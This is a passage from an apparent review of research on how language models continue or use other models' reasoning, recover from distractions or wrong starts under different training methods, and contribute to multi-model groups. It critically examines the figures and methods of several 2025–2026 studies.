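| DeepMath-1.5B | 17.4 | 14.5 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 29.4 | 10.4 | 70.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.9 | 16.8 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 27.4 | 17.5 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 18.9 | 76.4 | 75.3 |

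Li and Goyal conclude that the models cannot really continue the guide's reasoning, because with longer steers most do at least as well when forced to answer without continuing. Their figures support this for only three of the seven models, R1-Qwen-1.5B and its two further-trained versions, and only with the longest steers. The other four gained 8 to 19 points by continuing after the shortest steers, and one of them, OpenThinker3-1.5B, nearly tripled its score. The paper is right that the high scores after 80% of a trace come mostly from information already in the text, but its conclusion is too strong for the shorter steers.

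### Two missing checks

Measuring how much guidance helps requires knowing how often the model would have solved the same problems without it. Li and Goyal report no new unguided attempts on the selected problems. They rely on the rule that the model had solved each one at most once in eight attempts, but problems that are only fairly hard can meet this rule. If a model solves a problem on 15% of its attempts, its chance of succeeding at most once in eight is 0.85⁸ + 8 × 0.15 × 0.85⁷, or about 66%. Some successes after a steer would therefore have happened without it.

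This also affects the correlation of 0.81. A stronger model is probably closer to solving the shared problems alone, so it might score higher even if the guide didn't help it. Measuring how much each model improves between the shortest and the longest steer reduces this effect, because a constant ability to solve the problems unaided cancels out. This improvement has a correlation of about 0.5 with the benchmark score, which still suggests a positive relation, but ten models are too few to be sure.

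The paper also does not say that the researchers discarded guide traces with a wrong final answer, though it describes the guides' reasoning as correct but incomplete. QwQ-32B, one of the guides, scores 72.6% on Minerva Math and 83.1% on OlympiadBench, so without such a filter many of its traces on the hardest problems would be wrong. The paper reports that after 80% of the trace, only 22.6% of the steers given to R1-Qwen-32B contained the correct answer, which seems low if all the traces went on to reach it.

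Some of the shared problems may be impossible to get right. The five best models all score between 72% and 75% on Minerva Math, although they differ by several points on the other tests. Wrong reference answers or an overly strict grader could produce such a ceiling, and the affected problems would be concentrated among the shared ones, which ten models fail. The 9.2% maximum is therefore a poor estimate of how well models use correct guidance on problems with correct reference answers.

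### Partial reasoning that helped before the answer appeared

A later study, *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that models often benefit from incomplete reasoning. It paired three models that write the reasoning, called providers, with four weaker models that use it, called receivers. The providers were Qwen3-4B, a newer version of it trained for longer reasoning, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The receivers had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and included R1-Llama-8B, which Li and Goyal also tested.

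The researchers divided each provider's trace into ten parts and gave them to the receiver cumulatively, adding one part at a time until it had the whole trace. At each step, the receiver answered both with answer forcing and after continuing the reasoning. It made five attempts with each method, and the researchers counted the most common answer.

Working alone, the receivers solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, and the providers solved 70% to 84%. When the receivers were given a complete trace, the average difference between receiver and provider shrank to 0.17 points. That mostly shows that the receivers could copy an answer, so the results with incomplete traces are more informative.

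Cheng and colleagues compared the first step at which each receiver was correct with the step at which the answer first appeared in the text. With answer forcing, 94.5% of these first successes on AIME came when the answer was already in the text. When the receiver could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the answer appeared.

The researchers detected leakage by searching for the correct answer anywhere in the trace. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the correct one can appear by chance in an earlier calculation. The first figure is therefore probably slightly too high, and the true share of successes before leakage may be above 88.1%.

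Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the provider had stated the answer, even with answer forcing. The receivers often knew the answer already or could guess it. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles that require filling in a whole grid. Receivers first succeeded when the text contained an average of 82.8% of the grid with answer forcing, and 37.7% when they could continue.

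A receiver's own score mattered more on MMLU-Pro than with answer forcing on AIME. One of the four receivers solves three times as many AIME problems alone as another, but with answer forcing all four did almost equally well at every step, because copying an answer does not require much ability. On MMLU-Pro, the receivers kept roughly the same order until they had seen most of the trace, because their own knowledge contributed to the result.

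### How both results can be true

The 88.1% from Cheng and colleagues is a share of successes, while the 9.2% from Li and Goyal is a share of problems. Figures close to both could come from the same data if guidance worked on only ten problems out of a hundred, and on nine of those before the answer appeared.

The first-success figure also includes problems that the receiver can solve alone. The receiver would usually get these right from the first step, before the provider's reasoning comes close to the answer, so they would count as successes before leakage. The guidability test excludes nearly all such problems.

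Repeated chances also make early successes more likely. A receiver with an independent 10% chance of being right at each of ten steps would be right at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if the guidance never helped. Li and Goyal average over the steps, so an isolated lucky answer adds little to a model's score.

But these differences do not explain away all of the benefit. Cheng and colleagues separately examined AIME cases in which the receiver failed without any help and then succeeded before the answer had appeared. They found 494 of them. Twelve pairs and 90 problems give 1,080 combinations, so this happened in nearly half. In 235 cases, the provider's text mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations, and in 234 it supplied intermediate results. (The rest were unclear. A language model did the sorting, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of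 the 50 cases they checked.)

Some of these receivers were probably close to solving the problem already, because a receiver counts as failing here if a single vote across its five attempts gives the wrong answer. That is a much weaker condition than solving a problem at most once in eight attempts. The provider was also right on most of the AIME problems, whereas the guides may have been wrong on many of the problems that all ten of Li and Goyal's models failed.

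The choice of problems seems to matter most. On the problems in the individual subsets that at least one other model could solve, guidability was between 44% and 57%, including cases of leakage, which is much closer to the later study's results than to the 3 to 9% on the shared subset. Models apparently can build on another model's reasoning when a problem is somewhat beyond them, but rarely when it is far beyond them. Testing this properly would require correct guide traces, problems sorted by difficulty, and unguided attempts on the same problems.

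### The gap between the two models

If a model can only use help with problems slightly beyond its ability, a much stronger guide might help it little. Three studies are relevant, but none of them selects problems that the weaker model fails on its own. Their scores therefore combine the problems that guidance helps the model solve with those that guidance causes it to get wrong.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, had two small models continue ordinary step-by-step solutions by two larger ones on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. The small model received the question and the first part of the solution. The researchers divided each solution by the larger model's uncertainty rather than by length, using the probabilities that model had assigned to its own tokens, so the first quarter contains a quarter of the total uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

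| Model that continues | Alone | Gemma 4B's first 25 / 50 / 75% | Llama 70B's first 25 / 50 / 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 36.3 | 41.8 / 49.9 / 55.3 | 36.2 / 38.5 / 42.0 |
| Llama 8B | 47.8 | 43.6 / 53.2 / 63.8 | 42.2 / 46.3 / 50.1 |

A short opening can lower a model's score. Llama 8B scored about four to six points lower when it continued from the first quarter of either model's solution, a drop far larger than chance would explain with 5,000 problems. It may have had to follow an approach that it would not otherwise have used and could not finish.

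Llama 8B did better with Gemma 4B's openings than with Llama 70B's at all three points, which contradicts Lu and colleagues' conclusion that models continue best within their own family. A simpler explanation is that Gemma 4B was the better guide. It solved 68.1% of the problems alone, while Llama 70B solved 60.8% with more than ten times as many parameters. Both small models benefited more from the guide with the higher score. This is weak evidence because there were only two guides, but it suggests that a benchmark score may be more useful than size or family for choosing a guide.

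*Tandem* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the weaker model a summary instead of a raw trace. The larger model writes short notes under four headings (the goal, a plan, relevant facts and concrete steps), and the smaller one uses them to solve the problem. The table shows scores on the 474 counting and probability problems in MATH, with notes of up to about 1,000 tokens. All four models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

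| Model that answers | Alone | With 7B guide | With 14B guide | With 32B guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 59.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| 7B | 76.0 | – | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| 14B | 80.0 | – | – | 80.4 |
| 32B | 82.1 | – | – | – |

The paper argues that the gap between the models should be moderate, because a very small model cannot make full use of a large one's advice. Its evidence is that the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed far below its 32-billion-parameter guide. But that model gained 7.2 points, slightly more than the 6.5 points the 7-billion-parameter model gained from the same guide. It also did better with each larger guide, so the table shows no sign that a guide can be too strong. The argument holds only if success means reaching the guide's level. By that standard, the smallest model closed about a third of the gap and the 7-billion-parameter model closed all of it.

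The 7-billion-parameter model outperformed its 32-billion-parameter guide on MATH as a whole. The full system, which decides how many notes each problem needs, scored 83.5%, compared with 80.9% for the guide alone, and used 59% as much computation. Part of the advantage may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The guide scored 95.4% on MATH-500 in Li and Goyal's tests, which allowed 32,000 tokens, so it probably often ran out of tokens in the later study. The notes can also contain intermediate calculations, and some may have included the answer.

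In both studies, the weaker model doesn't control when it gets help. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to request it. The small model outputs a special command specifying a number of tokens, a larger model generates that many, and the small model continues. Training rewarded the small model more for solving a problem alone than with help, and penalized it for failing alone when help would have worked.

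With Qwen3-8B as the helper, Qwen3-1.7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 49.5%, even though the helper wrote only about 1% of the tokens. The helper alone scored 54.1%. Combining the paper's separate results for easy and hard benchmarks shows that the trained model would score about 44.2% if it could not call the helper, almost the same as the 44.1% from ordinary reinforcement learning without a helper. Nearly all of the roughly five-point gain over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came from the help itself.

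With the same helper, Qwen3-0.6B gained 5.9 points and Qwen3-1.7B gained 7.0. This closed 22% of the smaller model's gap to the helper and 60% of the larger model's. As in the study by Fu and colleagues, the weaker model gained about as many points but still ended up much further behind.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the helper after training. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family was slightly less useful than the 8-billion-parameter helper the small model had trained with. Even helpers no larger than the small model were better than none. Once a model has trained with a particular helper, a helper's usefulness therefore depends on more than its benchmark score.

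### Complete instructions for recent models

All of the models above are small by the standards of late 2026. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models played 56 small text-based games with hidden rules, such as which dial settings unlock a machine. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 5.

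Without information, the models averaged between 1.12 and 2.21. With a note of at most 300 characters from the game's designer stating all the rules, every model scored at least 4.61. This result is very different from that of the guidability test, but the model's task here is to apply a complete and certainly correct note rather than finish someone else's reasoning. Liu also kept only games in which one of the six models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, usually failed without the note and succeeded with it. All six scored so close to the maximum with the note that the scores can hardly show which model uses instructions best.

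Another part of the study, closer to continuing someone else's work, compared two ways of playing a game eight times. In one, a single agent made every attempt and remembered everything. In the other, a new agent took over after each attempt and received the complete record of screens and actions from the earlier ones. On the ten games where handing over had been most difficult for GPT-6.1 Sol, its new agents scored 4.29 in the later attempts and its single agent scored 4.24. GPT-6 Astra's new agents did slightly better than its single agent, and GPT-5.6 Terra's did slightly worse, a difference that could be due to chance. These models could evidently use a record they had not produced themselves, although it contained no reasoning.

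Agents did much worse when each received only a short note from the one before. With these notes, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 on the same ten games. When the agent writing the note could consult the full record of all earlier attempts, the score rose to 3.47 with notes of the same length. In the games for which Liu checked the notes, the share of rules stated correctly also rose, from 24% to 47%. The same model received the notes in both cases, so the difference came from the notes' content.

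## Training experiments on what makes a model recover

QwQ-32B and AM-Thinking-32B started from the same base model and have similar benchmark scores, but QwQ recovers from a distraction more than twice as often. The difference must come from their training, but we can't tell which part of it by comparing the finished models, because the two teams used different data and methods.

In a controlled experiment, researchers train several copies of one model and change only one part of the training, so any difference in recovery comes from that change or from chance. They can also test checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, to see whether recovery changes with the benchmark score. Because training is expensive, these experiments use small models, mostly of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly involve mathematics.

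### The teacher's influence

Li and Goyal suspected that distilled models inherit poor recovery from their teachers. They chose three teachers with similar benchmark scores: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking recovers by far the least often of the three. They collected reasoning traces from each teacher for about 8,000 mathematics problems, kept only the traces with correct answers, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

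The choice of teacher affected how often students recovered, but made little difference to their MATH-500 scores or guidability. From training step 300 onwards, AM-Thinking's students recovered significantly less often than other teachers' students (p ≤ 0.005), wherever the distraction appeared in the trace. Among students with 7 billion parameters, the gap was significant at every checkpoint. The same pattern appeared at three model sizes, so a single unlucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

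The training traces all ended in correct answers, so Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness lies in the style of reasoning. They did not identify which feature of that style is responsible. A larger experiment confirms that models trained on another model's correct traces copy its style. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 problems, and trained four base models on the verified solutions of each. DeepSeek's traces often jump to a new idea before following up the last one, and the models trained on them did the same.

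In that experiment, the style also affected benchmark scores. Across five mathematics tests, DeepSeek's students averaged 5 to 21 points lower than gpt-oss's. When the researchers removed the traces that jumped about the most, the average scores of DeepSeek's students rose by up to 3.6 points.

The two students based on Qwen2.5-7B both scored 95.0% on MATH-500, but one scored 52.1% and the other 64.5% on the 2024 AIME. In the teacher experiment on recovery, Li and Goyal measured their students' scores only on MATH-500, so a harder benchmark might have shown a difference between those students too.

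### Reinforcement learning after imitation

In their second experiment, Li and Goyal took AM-Thinking's two smaller students at step 400, when further imitation had stopped improving their results, and continued training them with reinforcement learning on the same kind of mathematics problem. They used GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that did better than their average.

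| Measure | Gain from reinforcement learning, in points |
|---|---|
| Recovery | 15.3 to 28.9 |
| Benchmark score (MATH-500) | 5.4 to 7.6 |
| Guidability | 8.3 to 8.7 |

The gain in recovery closed the gap to the students of QwQ and Qwen3. Some of the gain may reflect greater reliability, since a model that makes fewer mistakes in general will also make fewer after returning to the original question. But recovery rose at least twice as much as the benchmark score, so reliability is unlikely to explain all of it.

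Reinforcement learning can also undo the effects of much worse imitation data, at least on the benchmark score. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, inserted errors into worked solutions to GSM8K's primary-school problems and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 361 versions of the data. When every example was corrupted, the average score after imitation fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% whatever the data had been. (These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right.)

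Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between scores after imitation and scores after reinforcement learning. This was nearly inevitable because the final scores differed so little, with even the worst only 1.8 points below the score for uncorrupted data. They did not disturb the models' reasoning after training, so the experiment can't show whether the models also became similar in their ability to recover.

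### Small, selected training sets

LIMO-32B, which was trained on only 817 carefully selected examples, had the lowest recovery rate of the fifteen models. To test whether small training sets cause poor recovery, Li and Goyal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four sets: LIMO's examples, 600 difficult problems with long solutions, the full set of about 8,000, and the full set combined with LIMO's examples.

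The small training sets made recovery erratic, though not always worse. Among checkpoints with nearly the same benchmark score, recovery rates varied widely with the small sets but were similar with the two large ones. One of the large sets contained all of LIMO's examples, so the examples themselves probably did not cause the erratic recovery. LIMO-32B's poor result could therefore partly reflect which checkpoint its developers happened to release.

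The number of training steps may matter as well as the amount of data. Li and Goyal report fine-tuning for five passes through the data in batches of 64 examples, which gives about 625 steps for 8,000 examples but 47 for 600. If the small sets followed the same schedule, the erratic checkpoints came from a much earlier stage of training, when a model is still changing quickly.

### Practising on failed attempts

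Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model little about problems it nearly always solves. GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts in a group, and if all the attempts are correct, there are no differences. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 attempts in a group right 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), and otherwise it usually gets only one or two wrong.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made a model's rare mistakes more common in training by starting it partway through a failed attempt. They had R1-Qwen-1.5B try each of 7,500 problems 128 times and selected the 2,147 that it solved between 121 and 127 times. For each, they took one failed attempt and cut it at a point where the model would still reach the right answer about half the time. They then trained the model to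 finish from that point, rewarding correct answers. A simpler version always kept the first half of the failed attempt.

For comparison, they gave the same model ordinary reinforcement learning on the same easy problems, and on an equal number of new ones that it solved about half the time. They tested recovery on 131 MATH-500 problems that every version sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each version continued from the first 10 to 90% of one of its own failed attempts. In a separate test, it continued from part of a correct attempt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last two columns give the results when the model continued from the first 30% of an attempt.

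| Training | Average of five benchmarks | The 131 problems, from scratch | After a wrong start | After a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (R1-Qwen-1.5B) | 40.6 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary, easy problems | 40.7 | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary, medium problems | 44.0 | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failed starts, selected length | 44.5 | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failed starts, first half | 44.3 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

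The third and fourth rows are the clearest evidence in this literature that training can change recovery without changing the benchmark score. The two versions are almost equal on the benchmarks and on the 131 problems from scratch, but after a wrong start they are more than 10 points apart. Ordinary training on medium problems raised the benchmark average by 3.4 points and did not improve recovery at all. (The two-point fall is small enough to be chance with 131 problems.)

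Each version continued from its own failed attempts, which weakens the test because training may have changed where in an attempt the errors occur. If a version's mistakes tend to come late, the first 30% of a failed attempt may contain no error, leaving little to recover from. Giving every version the same wrong starts would rule this out.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to solve problems starting from the opening of a weaker model's wrong solution. As the models improved, the training software lengthened these openings, up to half of the wrong solution, to keep the success rate near 75%. The smaller model averaged 42.2% over five benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO, and the larger averaged 44.9%, compared with 43.0%.

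The method also worked for an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent succeeded in unfamiliar rooms 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% after ordinary training. Xu and colleagues did not run a separate recovery test on new problems, but in a related training run they tracked how much a wrong start lowered accuracy on the training problems. The drop averaged 6.9 points over the run and 3.9 near the end, which suggests that recovery improved too.

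### Adding failures to imitation

A model can also learn from failed attempts by imitation, if someone first adds a successful ending. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, cut each failed attempt in half, let the model try five times to finish it and kept the endings that reached the right answer. They then trained the model to reproduce only those endings, so that it would not learn the earlier mistakes.

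After training on 6,000 examples of recovering from failed attempts, R1-Qwen-7B scored 37.5% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. Failed attempts come mostly from hard problems, so the two training sets probably also differed in difficulty, which may explain part of the gain.

Chen and colleagues measured recovery only by counting phrases. On the 2024 AIME, the model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the model trained on correct solutions. This is weak evidence of recovery. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum and colleagues identify doubt as a central recovery mechanism, but the model Yang and colleagues studied expressed doubt in nearly all of its failures as well.

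For some tasks, the benchmark score partly measures recovery. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) tested models on a maze-like network where a model sees only the next possible moves, so even a good solver runs into dead ends. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on examples of failed paths, each labelled with the point to return to. Its success rate on these puzzles was 72.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on successful paths. On small Sudokus and a block-stacking task, where a solver can see the whole problem from the start, the gains were 13 to 27 points.

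These models had an easier task than models that must recover from an injected distraction, which stays in their context in full. When one of these models generated a request to backtrack, the software deleted the failed path from its context, leaving at most a short note.

### Effects on the use of guidance

Training a model to recover may make it worse at using help. In Kim and colleagues' test, a correct start raised accuracy by 20 points for the original model but by only about 12 for the two versions trained on failed starts. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong starts was 32 points for the original model and less than 19 for those two versions. They seem to have learned to rely less on the existing text, whether it is right or wrong. The models wrote the correct starts themselves, so training might affect their use of a stronger model's guidance differently.

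Li and Goyal's student models improved in both respects after reinforcement learning, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But their guidability rose only slightly more than their benchmark score, so they may have become better at solving the problems rather than at using guidance.

Training a model to continue from correct partial solutions can lower its score when it works alone. When Xu and colleagues did this with correct partial solutions from the same weak model, benchmark averages were about 3 points lower than with ordinary training. A model that always starts with part of the work done gets less practice at beginning a problem, which the benchmarks require.

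*CataOPD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by removing the help before the model learned from the result. When a model failed every attempt at a problem, a teacher gave it hints about the method. If the model then found the answer, it learned to reproduce its own solution without the hints. Average scores on eight test sets were 0.8 to 2.1 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The printed scores fit sets of 128 questions each, so the smallest gain is equivalent to about eight more correct answers across all eight sets. The tests gave the models no hints, so they do not show whether the models became better at using hints.

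Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with a helper improved the use of help but produced the same unaided score as ordinary reinforcement learning. Use of guidance can therefore also change independently of the benchmark score.

### Does exposure to failure explain recovery?

Li and Goyal propose that their results occur because imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning "exposes models to failed trajectories and explicitly rewards recovery". They leave this explanation for others to test.

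The results from failed starts support the idea that exposure matters. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout, and recovery improved only when the model began from failures. But ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not the model made a mistake on the way, so it does not explicitly reward recovery. When the answer is wrong, it discourages the whole attempt, including any good steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) took failed attempts at the 2025 AIME and kept only the steps before the first error. Standard training makes no use of these steps, although continuing from them could lead to correct answers that ordinary attempts had missed.

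Longer reasoning could also explain why models recover, because reinforcement learning often makes traces longer. Xu and colleagues' smaller model wrote almost twice as much per answer as it did with ordinary GRPO. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested the effect of length separately, using 193 partial solutions with one digit changed in each. Before reinforcement learning, the model recovered 8.8% of the time. Altering its internal activity to make it write more raised this to 17.9% at best, and a stronger alteration lowered it to 7.3%. Extra length seems to help a little, but it does not produce reliable recovery.

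The proposed explanation also cannot account for the teacher experiment, in which all the students learned by imitating correct traces but some recovered much better than others. A correct trace can still include failed attempts, since reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it and start again. QwQ's traces might contain more of these recoveries than AM-Thinking's, or clearer ones. Counting them would be a simple test, but Li and Goyal do not report a count.

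Among the finished models, reinforcement learning was neither necessary for good recovery nor enough to guarantee it. QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and AM-Thinking-32B all had it, but two much smaller distilled models, Qwen3-1.7B and OpenThinker3-1.5B, recovered more often than any of them, even though OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from QwQ-32B. AM-Thinking-32B was among the worst of the fifteen models at recovering. The three large models might still have recovered even less often without reinforcement learning.

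DeepScaleR and DeepMath make a fairer comparison, because both are R1-Qwen-1.5B with added reinforcement learning. They score seven or eight points higher than the original model on the mathematics benchmarks and more than 20 points higher on recovery, which is close to the gains in the controlled experiment. Their recovery on code improved by at least as much, although both were trained on mathematics.

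Kim and colleagues started from the same model and took their medium problems from DeepScaleR's training data, yet ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve recovery in their test. The type of disturbance could explain the difference. DeepScaleR had to abandon an irrelevant passage, which requires only detecting that it belongs to another problem. In Kim and colleagues' later test, the models had to find an error in their own work on the right problem. The length of training could also matter. Running both recovery tests on both models would help settle this.

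### Why the link between score and recovery varies

The experiments show no fixed relation between benchmark score and recovery. Changing the teacher changed recovery but left the MATH-500 score about the same. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised both. Training on medium problems raised the score but left recovery from wrong starts unchanged, while training on failed starts raised both.

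The correlation between score and recovery across finished models therefore depends on how their training differed. Among R1-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR and DeepMath, which differ mainly in reinforcement learning, the two with higher scores also recover far more often. Among QwQ-32B, AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, which all started from Qwen2.5-32B, AM-Thinking has the highest score and LIMO the lowest, but they recover about equally rarely. A comparison that mixes both kinds of difference, like the one with fifteen models, can easily produce a correlation near zero even though particular training methods reliably improve both abilities.

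For the same reason, the results from the fifteen models may not apply to newer ones. If developers now routinely include failed starts or misleading tool results in training, the models with the best scores might also recover best. If they add only harder problems, scores could keep rising while recovery stays the same.

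## Whether solo scores predict a model's value to a group of models

The experiments so far gave one model a piece of foreign text and graded its answer. Developers also build systems from several models. A router may send each question to the model that seems best suited to it, several models may debate and revise their answers, or one model may merge drafts from others. A developer choosing a model for such a system needs to know how much adding it improves the group's results. One large study found almost no relation between this contribution and a model's solo score, its benchmark score on the same dataset. But the study's method could easily have hidden a relation, and other experiments suggest that stronger models usually help a group more, with some striking exceptions.

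### Measuring a contribution

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measure a model's contribution by removing it from the group:

contribution of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the full group, and v is the score that a set of models reaches with a given method on a given dataset. This difference, called the leave-one-out contribution, is near zero if the group does just as well without the model, and negative if the group does better without it.

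Suppose three models take the same 100-question test, and a perfect router sends each question to a model that can solve it. Model A can solve questions 1 to 70, B can solve 11 to 75, and C can solve 71 to 100, so together they solve all 100.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo score | 70 | 65 | 30 |
| Score of the other two together | 90 | 100 | 75 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 10 | 0 | 25 |
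| Shapley value | 40 | 32.5 | 27.5 |

Model C has by far the lowest solo score but contributes the most to the group, because it is the only model that can solve questions 76 to 100. Model B contributes nothing, because A and C together can solve every question that B can.

The last row uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. It imagines the group forming one model at a time, records how much each model adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

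φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of other models that could already be present, including the empty set, and n is the size of the group. In a group of three, the weight is 1/3 when no other model is present, 1/6 for each case where one other model is present, and 1/3 when both are present. For A this gives 70/3 + (75 − 65)/6 + (100 − 30)/6 + (100 − 90)/3 = 40.

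The three models rank in the same order by Shapley value as by solo score, but not by leave-one-out contribution. This is partly because the Shapley value counts what a model adds to an empty group, which is its solo score (above whatever score counts as zero). In a group of three, that term has a weight of one third. The leave-one-out contribution doesn't include it.

Feng and colleagues define a model's worth to the group as its Shapley value, but they use leave-one-out for their main comparison because it needs 9 runs for a group of eight, while the Shapley value needs 256. In a check on one group of four models, the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.42.

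### Twelve of fifteen settings without a clear relation

The study used five pools of models:

- four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, for general instructions, mathematics, programming and long texts
- seven open models with roughly 8 to 30 billion parameters
- four open models with more than 100 billion parameters
- three commercial models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8
- eight research models, each trained for a different task.

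Feng and colleagues tested these pools on twelve datasets, from science questions to programming, using twelve methods of combining models. Four methods route questions among the models, four let the models exchange text, and four train the models or a component that combines their answers.

Solo score and leave-one-out contribution had no significant rank correlation in 12 of 15 settings, which combined five pools of models with three kinds of method. In the other three, the correlation was weak (at most 0.29), and none of those settings involved the larger open models or the commercial ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that solo benchmarks are often a poor guide to a model's value in a group.

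The groups themselves seemed to work. For each pool and type of task, the researchers took the dataset and method with the largest benefit. In these cases, the full group scored 11.5 points higher on average than the group with one member missing. This is a best case, and it does not show that a group is worth the extra computation. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent on the same computing budget. After their prompts were automatically improved, the team gained 0.112 in success rate and the single agent 0.097, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

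### What could hide a relation

Each of the 15 correlations mixes results from different datasets, and a solo score depends heavily on the dataset. Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a later part of the study, scores 78.3% on a test of cultural knowledge and 2.3% on AssayBench, which asks for a ranking of genes. Both tests are among the twelve. An invented example shows what such differences can do:

| Dataset | Solo scores of three models | Their contributions |
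|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90, 85, 80 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Hard | 30, 25, 20 | 6, 4, 2 |

Within each dataset, the better model always contributes more, so the rank correlation is 1. Ranking all six results together gives squared rank differences that add up to 28 and lowers the correlation to 1 − 168/210 = 0.2, which is within the range of the published values. A developer choosing between models for one task needs the correlation within a dataset, which Feng and colleagues do not report.

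Their significance test has a related limitation. As they describe it, the test shuffles results only within each model, so the differences between models remain. The test can detect whether a model contributes more on datasets where it scores higher, but is a poor test of whether better models contribute more.

The models within a pool may also have solo scores too similar to show a strong correlation. If solo scores and contributions had a correlation of 0.6 across models in general, and a pool covered only a third of the usual spread in solo scores, the standard correction for restricted range would give an expected correlation of about 0.24 within the pool. Random error lowers it further, because a contribution is the difference between two measured scores and some of the datasets are small. On the 99 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, and many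 contributions are only a few points.

A model's contribution to a group is very different from its guidability, so even a true correlation of zero would not mean that strong models are bad at using other models' reasoning. In the example with the perfect router, B contributes nothing even though it never sees any output from A or C. The real pools contain similar overlaps. One has both the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B and a version for long texts, and on short questions the group could probably lose either one with little effect on its performance. In at least five of the twelve methods, the pool's models never read one another's work, because a router picks one of them or a separate model merges their drafts.

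A model's contribution to a group also depends on the software around it. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) calculated Shapley values for agents of different sizes that propose strategies and vote on them. When the researchers added a shared memory, the value of the 32-billion-parameter agent fell on every type of task, while the values of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents generally rose.

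### Training one model while its partners stay the same

Feng and colleagues also ran a training experiment that avoids some of these problems. They trained Qwen 3.6 27B as a member of a group with three larger models, which they did not change. The three larger models' score without Qwen is therefore constant, so any difference in the group's score between two versions of Qwen is a difference in Qwen's contribution.

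Their method, compositional reinforcement learning, rewards Qwen when the group's final answer is right, whether or not Qwen's own answer was. The training software doesn't have to run the partners alone on every question to work out what Qwen added. Like GRPO, the method compares each attempt with the average for the same question, and the partners' score without Qwen is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out.

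The researchers tested three ways of combining models' answers on eight tasks. In LLM-Blender, a model merges the best drafts. In debate, the models revise their answers after reading one another's. SLM-MUX runs several models in parallel and derives an answer from their outputs. The table shows average percentage scores over the eight tasks.

| Version of Qwen 3.6 27B | Alone | LLM-Blender | Debate | SLM-MUX |
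|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.4 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Told how the group works | 49.8 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Imitation of successful group work | 52.4 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Solo reward (GRPO) | 52.6 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Solo reward (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 52.0 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Group reward | 52.3 to 54.7 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

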